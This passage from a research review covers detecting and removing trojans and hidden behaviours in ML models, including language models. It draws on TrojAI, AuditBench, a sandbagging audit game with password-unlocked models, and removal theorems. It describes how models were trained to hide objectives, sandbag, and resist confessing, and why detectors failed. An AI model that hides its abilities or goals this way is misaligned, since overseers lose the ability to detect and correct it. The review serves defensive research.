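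In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an audit of a language model in which they had planted the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams identified it. The teams could use several tools, including sparse autoencoders, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

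A later audit by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic went much worse for the auditors. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which one team supplied five language models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless they received a password. The password was a string of rarely used tokens for one sandbagger and, for the other, a change from four-space to two-space indentation in the description of the available tools. Unlike the trigger in a usual trojan, the password turned the bad behaviour off.

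The auditing team of three or four people had the models' weights, their test transcripts and a weaker model it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly and was at least 90% confident that all three harmless models were sandbagging. The only model it recommended deploying was a sandbagger. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers to test questions. This raised its total to two correct out of five.

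Five models are too few to measure how good the auditors were. A team that tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The game is more informative about why particular methods failed. The harmless models had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these set off probes meant to detect deception. Training on one correct answer to a test question always brought out the sandbaggers' full abilities, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. A developer might therefore be able to remove sandbagging without knowing which models had it.

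*AuditBench* uses many more models and an automated auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to discourage the model from confessing, which gave 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with a model and, in most tests, use one other tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

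With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. With the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, it succeeded in 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped on some models and hurt on others, and none matched the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. The agent was told that every model contained a planted behaviour, and it had ten chances to name it, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a clean model.

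### Why training may not hide things well

The hardest mechanisms in the theorems are planted, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce anything like them. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on an objective, and evading a detector doesn't improve that performance unless the detector's verdicts influence the objective. A cryptographic trojan requires somebody to choose a secret key and arrange the model around it, and ARC doubts that ordinary training would do anything so precise.

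In some cryptographic trojans, such as the Fourier-feature trojan, the attacker computes the trigger outside the network, so no part of the network has to recognise it. A deceptive model has no outside helper, so some computation inside it must recognise that it has left training. A defender can look for that computation, though it may be hard to distinguish from the many harmless ways in which a model responds to its circumstances.

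The main reply is that a mechanism can be hard to find even if it was not hidden on purpose. ARC points out that researchers already understand little of how most trained networks work, so a mechanism can be obscure without cryptography. But a developer has one advantage over a buyer because it can watch the whole of training. ARC suggests, without having tested the idea, that records of training might help expose a deceptive model, much as the attacker's key would expose the trojan in ARC's circuit construction.

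The sandbagging game gives some indirect support to the view that accidental mechanisms are easier to find. Taylor and colleagues say that their models may be harder to detect than models that learned to sandbag by accident, because the red team trained the sandbagging policy into them directly. The models didn't need to reason in writing about when to sandbag, so auditors could not catch them by reading such reasoning. But accidental sandbagging could instead be harder to detect, because a model that reasons about its strategy might adapt when someone tries to bring out its real abilities. Such sandbagging might also survive the brief training that unlocked these models.

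### Why unplanted mechanisms may be more diffuse

Researchers make most model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about one behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves readable traces in a small part of the model's internal representations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may therefore be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour developed more diffusely. A behaviour that grew gradually out of millions of varied examples might leave traces spread across the model and mixed with everything else the model had learned.

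In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. The way the researchers discouraged confessions also affected how hard the models were to audit. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% for the hardest, although both sets of models had the same 14 behaviours.

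Szablewski and colleagues tested the diffuseness argument more directly. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military conversations. Some finished models learned a quirk through further training. For others, the researchers reran part of the original post-training with altered data, so the models learned the quirk along with their normal behaviour. In a third group, clean models learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

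The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk might be easier to find. They then looked for the quirks using several methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The table shows how often the activation oracles identified the quirk.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
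|---|---|
| Directly trained, average over all training methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original post-training | 10.8% |
| Imitating another model, average | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model trained on preferred and rejected answers after it was finished | 6.0% |
| Imitating a model whose original post-training had altered data | 4.8% |

The large drop for quirks learned in the original post-training supports the view that natural mechanisms are harder to find than narrowly planted ones. The imitation results complicate this explanation, because those models learned their quirks after their original post-training, yet the quirks were just as hard to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that much of the signal in ordinary model organisms may come from the unnatural style of their training data, which a model doesn't pick up when it learns from another model's normal-sounding answers.

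Diluting the training data did not reliably hide a quirk either. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, activation oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks learned earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they altered only one late stage.

More recent work shows that making a model organism more realistic can also make it easier to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these small models with the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into likely words. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their original abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 for scores on a general knowledge test and 0.61 for the quality of ordinary conversation.

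Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80 models that used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. When they retrained these models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. Crude planting can therefore damage a model in ways that make the behaviour harder to detect with some tools, while leaving traces that make it easier to detect with others. The logit lens was also the exception in the earlier study, where the Italian-food quirk was no harder to detect with it when the model had learned the quirk in the original post-training.

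Wang and colleagues also planted biases that a medical model might learn from ordinary data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily when the patient is a woman. These biases are closer to natural trojans than a preference for submarines is, but the researchers still chose them and trained them into the model. An AI auditor's success again depended on how well the model had kept its original abilities and style.

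The evidence that natural mechanisms are more diffuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are easy to find, but it all comes from behaviours planted in models that may differ greatly from the systems people worry about. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, which they think are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour. A better test would take a harmful behaviour discovered in an ordinarily trained model and check whether existing detectors could have found it without prior information about it. Even then, detectors might do worse on behaviours that remain hidden, because the test could only include ones that someone had managed to discover.

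## Assumptions that make the benchmarks harder than practice

Some of TrojAI's rules made detection harder than it would be for many real defenders. Detectors had to work without human help or the training data, and on limited hardware. They also had to determine whether each model contained a trojan, whereas a defender may be able to make a model safe without knowing this.

### Time, hardware and human judgement

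Reese and colleagues write that NIST initially ran each submission on a virtual machine with ten processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one 32 GB graphics card. For the object-detection models that existing scanners took 50 hours to check, the ten-minute limit required a scanner 300 times faster. A buyer vetting one model for an important job could allow the full 50 hours and use better hardware, but a public repository that scanned every upload could not, so TrojAI's limits are closer to the repository's. Extra time would mainly help trigger inversion, which could try more target classes and starting points.

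A buyer can also run several detectors on the same model. The leaderboard ranked submissions separately, but TrojAI's evaluators later combined them and found that combinations of detectors from several teams worked better than combinations from one team. Combining detectors improved results on the test models, but results on the holdout models varied.

The evaluators chose not to send the test models to the teams because researchers might then have solved some cases by hand, for example by studying a model's inputs and outputs. In practice, a buyer with skilled analysts can use these manual methods.

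How much people can help depends on the trojan. The evaluators entered the SaTML contest with a tool called FEUD, which describes a reconstructed trigger in words and then draws new pictures of it. People who saw the pictures picked the right trigger 92% of the time for a clownfish and 88% for a sandwich, but only 5% for wood grain and 3% for an apple, which is worse than guessing. The auditors in the sandbagging game also did badly, even though they had the models' weights. TrojAI therefore excluded human help that is useful but unreliable.

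### Models without easy giveaways

TrojAI's accuracy standards removed some trojans that a buyer would catch without a detector. If planting a trojan damages a model's ordinary performance, the buyer's acceptance tests may reveal the damage. For example, many of the trojaned models in *ToxScreen* were so easy to jailbreak that they would probably have failed an ordinary audit. A benchmark that excludes damaged models tests detectors on better-hidden trojans.

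The quality rules that made trojans harder to find also made clean models harder to mistake for trojaned ones, and it is unclear which effect was larger. A buyer's clean models may be less accurate and easier to fool, and would then cause more false alarms.

### What a developer can check

TrojAI withheld the training data because a buyer would usually lack it. A developer checking its own model has far more evidence, including the training data, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the logs.

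The training data, earlier checkpoints and a partial rerun of training could each expose a trojan that is hard to find in the finished model. A fixed trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" has to appear in many poisoned examples, so the developer can search the data for unusual phrases that keep occurring with the same response. If someone notices suspicious behaviour, the developer can test earlier checkpoints to find when it began and examine the data used at that point. The developer can also repeat part of the training from a checkpoint. If the result differs from the saved weights by more than normal computing variation, somebody may have edited the saved weights by hand.

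A developer who finds suspicious training data can delete it and retrain, which a buyer usually can't do. Many organisations are partly in both positions, because they fine-tune a public model on their own data. They can fully inspect the last stage of training but almost nothing about the earlier ones.

Even a developer cannot check everything. Reese and colleagues warn that a model trained in-house may contain a trojan, because modern systems need too much data for anyone to validate every example, and some of it comes from the internet. Researchers have shown that attackers can poison data collected on that scale. An insider who plants a trojan may also be able to alter the logs. The theorem of Pichler and colleagues rules out a universal test for poisoning, even when the defender has the whole training set.

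### Removing a trojan without finding it

A defender doesn't have to rely on detection alone. Reese and colleagues recommend combining it with careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, input filters and continuous monitoring. A filter that rejects inputs containing the trigger can stop an attack even if the detector missed the trojan.

A defender can sometimes remove a trojan that no efficient detector could find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

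Vafa explains the idea with a calculator that occasionally gives wrong answers. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, the user picks a random number r, uses the calculator to compute (595 + r) + (1431 − r), and repeats with new values of r. The most common answer is almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which sums the calculator gets wrong. If the calculator gets a random 15% of sums wrong, each attempt needs three calculations and so succeeds at least 55% of the time.

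For a machine learning model, let D be the distribution of inputs and their correct answers, and let f̃ be the model that the supplier delivers. The defender uses f̃ to produce a new model g. Let G be the distribution of g, which is random because the defender makes random choices. The method is secure if there is a distribution G_ideal, which depends on D but not on f̃, such that for every f̃ with an error of at most ε₀:

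- g has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability;
- the total variation distance between G and G_ideal is negligible.

The attacker can choose any f̃ that is accurate enough, but the choice has almost no effect on g. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers more than triggers. It would also remove the behaviour in their example of a tax-fraud classifier that always clears people on a secret list.

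The defender can check the accuracy of f̃ on a sample. The method's security then depends on the assumption that the distribution D belongs to a family with a suitable mathematical structure. The attacker controls the model and may target any input, but doesn't control the distribution or the facts the model is supposed to predict. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is chosen at random.

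### Which tasks the removal theorems cover

Removal is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender could otherwise discard the supplier's model and start again. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal can take fewer resources for three families of tasks.

| The correct answers are close to | What the defender obtains | Accuracy the supplied model needs | Saving over training afresh |
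|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of n two-valued inputs | A complete clean model | Error rate of at most (τ/12)² | Much less computing time for some functions, such as shallow decision trees |
| A linear function of n numbers | One answer at a time, within δ of a clean answer | Most answers within δ/(20n) | No labelled data, instead of at least about n examples |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | One answer at a time, within δ of a clean answer | Most answers within δ divided by roughly (nd²)^d | No labelled data, instead of a number that grows like a power of n |

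All three results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs.

The first family consists of Fourier-heavy functions. Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and it is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has a size of at least τ. The defender queries the supplied model with a standard algorithm, Goldreich–Levin, to find which products have large weights. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of products, whether or not it contains a trojan, so an attacker could not change the list without making the model too inaccurate. The defender then estimates the weights from trusted data and discards the supplied model, keeping only the list.

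Suppose a defender wants the value of a linear function at an input x*. The defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to x*. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong outputs. Each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space, so an attacker gains almost nothing by corrupting the outputs around x*.

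This is an advantage over randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples. Smoothing adds noise to an input many times and takes the model's most frequent answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. Smoothing would then return the attacker's answer, while the model's overall accuracy would hardly change.

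The supplied model must be very accurate. Decision trees with 128 yes-or-no inputs and a depth of seven are Fourier-heavy with τ = 1/64, and the theorem covers all of them only if the supplied model is wrong on at most one input in about 590,000. In the linear case with 100 inputs, most of the supplied model's answers must be 2,000 times more precise than the answers the defender wants. The attacker can still choose where the final answer falls within the error the defender accepts, although a refined method stops the attacker from shifting the average answer if the noise in the true data is harmless.

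No removal method of this kind can work for every task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the supplied model is about as useful as collecting the same number of labelled examples, so removal saves nothing. They call their results preliminary and leave open whether removal is also possible for broader families of tasks that are common in real data. Nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs or holding a conversation belongs to a family that allows removal.

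### TrojAI's removal scores

TrojAI's teams tried to remove trojans from models that the theorems don't cover. The programme measured their success by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

If a method cuts a trojan's ASR from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy reduces the score. For language models, the MMLU score replaces accuracy.

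SRI did best on the 2024 image models that Reese and colleagues discuss. Its network compared each input's activations with those of 300 reference images, and SRI used it either to reject suspicious inputs or to correct their activations.

| Method | ASR afterwards | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting some weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
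| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The report also gives the last score as 0.94, which fits the other figures better. If half the models were clean, and ASR and accuracy were close to 100% at the start, the trojaned models would average about 0.89 and the clean ones 0.98, for an overall score of 0.94. The scores for the other two methods fit the same calculation.

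The best entry for language models had a fidelity score of only 0.52, and its trojans still worked 66% of the time. Even that score overstates its success, because a method that changes nothing gets full marks on every clean model. The average MMLU scores imply that 9 of the 21 language models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. Two other entries reduced the attack success rate further, to 41% and 58%, but their models' MMLU scores fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions. Their fidelity scores were 0.30 and 0.22, both lower than the score for doing nothing.

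The gap between images and language doesn't show that trojans are inherently harder to remove from language models, because SRI had more data to work with. It trained its image network on 288 models from an earlier round, half of them trojaned, and used up to 20 triggered images from each trojaned model, while the language-model teams had two training models. A buyer would rarely have any triggered inputs, so the image result may overstate what a buyer could achieve. SRI's method also worked less well when tested with reference images from a different domain, where the ASR was 29% instead of 18%.

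Other methods need no examples of trojans. SEAM, from Peraton and Indiana University, trains a model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its task and any trojan. It then retrains the model on its task with a small set of correctly labelled data. Like the methods in the theorems, SEAM can remove a trojan that nobody has detected, but without proof that the trojan is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and note that treating a model that was already clean lowers its accuracy somewhat with no benefit.

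### Who chooses the random numbers

A defender can prevent some undetectable trojans by controlling the randomness in training. The Fourier-feature trojan depends on a secret direction in the first layer's weights, which training never changes. A buyer who supplied the random numbers could compare them with that layer in the finished model and spot any substitution.

The same check would work against the deep-network trojan of Bogdanov and colleagues, in which the random first layer also stays frozen. If the buyer draws that layer's weights, suitable keys will still exist, but under the cryptographic assumption nobody can efficiently find one as good as the attacker would have had by drawing the weights.

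This comparison verifies only one layer. The supplier could still train the other layers on poisoned data, edit their weights afterwards or add a component that checks signatures. In most modern networks, training also changes every layer, so the finished weights don't match the starting numbers and a simple comparison is impossible.

To rule out later edits, the buyer would need resource-intensive proof that the supplier carried out the whole training run as agreed. The buyer could instead repeat the run, but a buyer able to do that might not have needed the supplier. Neither check would reveal poison in the agreed data, because a supplier who trains on that data as agreed still plants the trojan.

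Whoever draws the random numbers must also be trustworthy. A bank that supplied its own numbers could plant a trojan and hide it from a regulator. To prevent this, the bank and the regulator can each commit to a secret list of numbers, then reveal both lists and combine them, so that neither controls the result. A developer training its own model has no supplier to worry about, but an insider could tamper with the software that generates the numbers.

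### Help without a guarantee

A sceptic could object that extra time, staff and records help only against weaknesses that somebody already knows to look for, and this is largely true of the cryptographic trojans. In the proof for the Fourier-feature trojan, the detector already has every weight and all the training data, so having the developer's copy of the data would not help. Human analysts would have no advantage either, because the proof covers every efficient method.

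More computing time helps the defender very little. If finding a trojan takes twice as long each time the attacker raises the security parameter by one, the attacker can cancel out a 300-fold increase in the defender's computing time by raising the parameter by nine.

Verified randomness stops the Fourier-feature trojan, but a defender would not know to check the first layer if researchers had not published the attack. The sceptic's objection does not apply to the removal theorems, because they cover every possible trojan in the supplied model, including kinds that nobody has invented. But they rely on the assumption that the correct answers have a simple structure, which a defender may be unable to establish for a real task.

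The objection is weaker for trojans planted with poisoned data, the kind TrojAI mostly used. A developer who can search the data, compare checkpoints and retrain may well find or remove trojans that a contest detector would miss. If the developer also controlled the random numbers and the training run, an attacker would have few ways to plant a trojan except through the data, but the developer would still have no test to guarantee that the data was clean.
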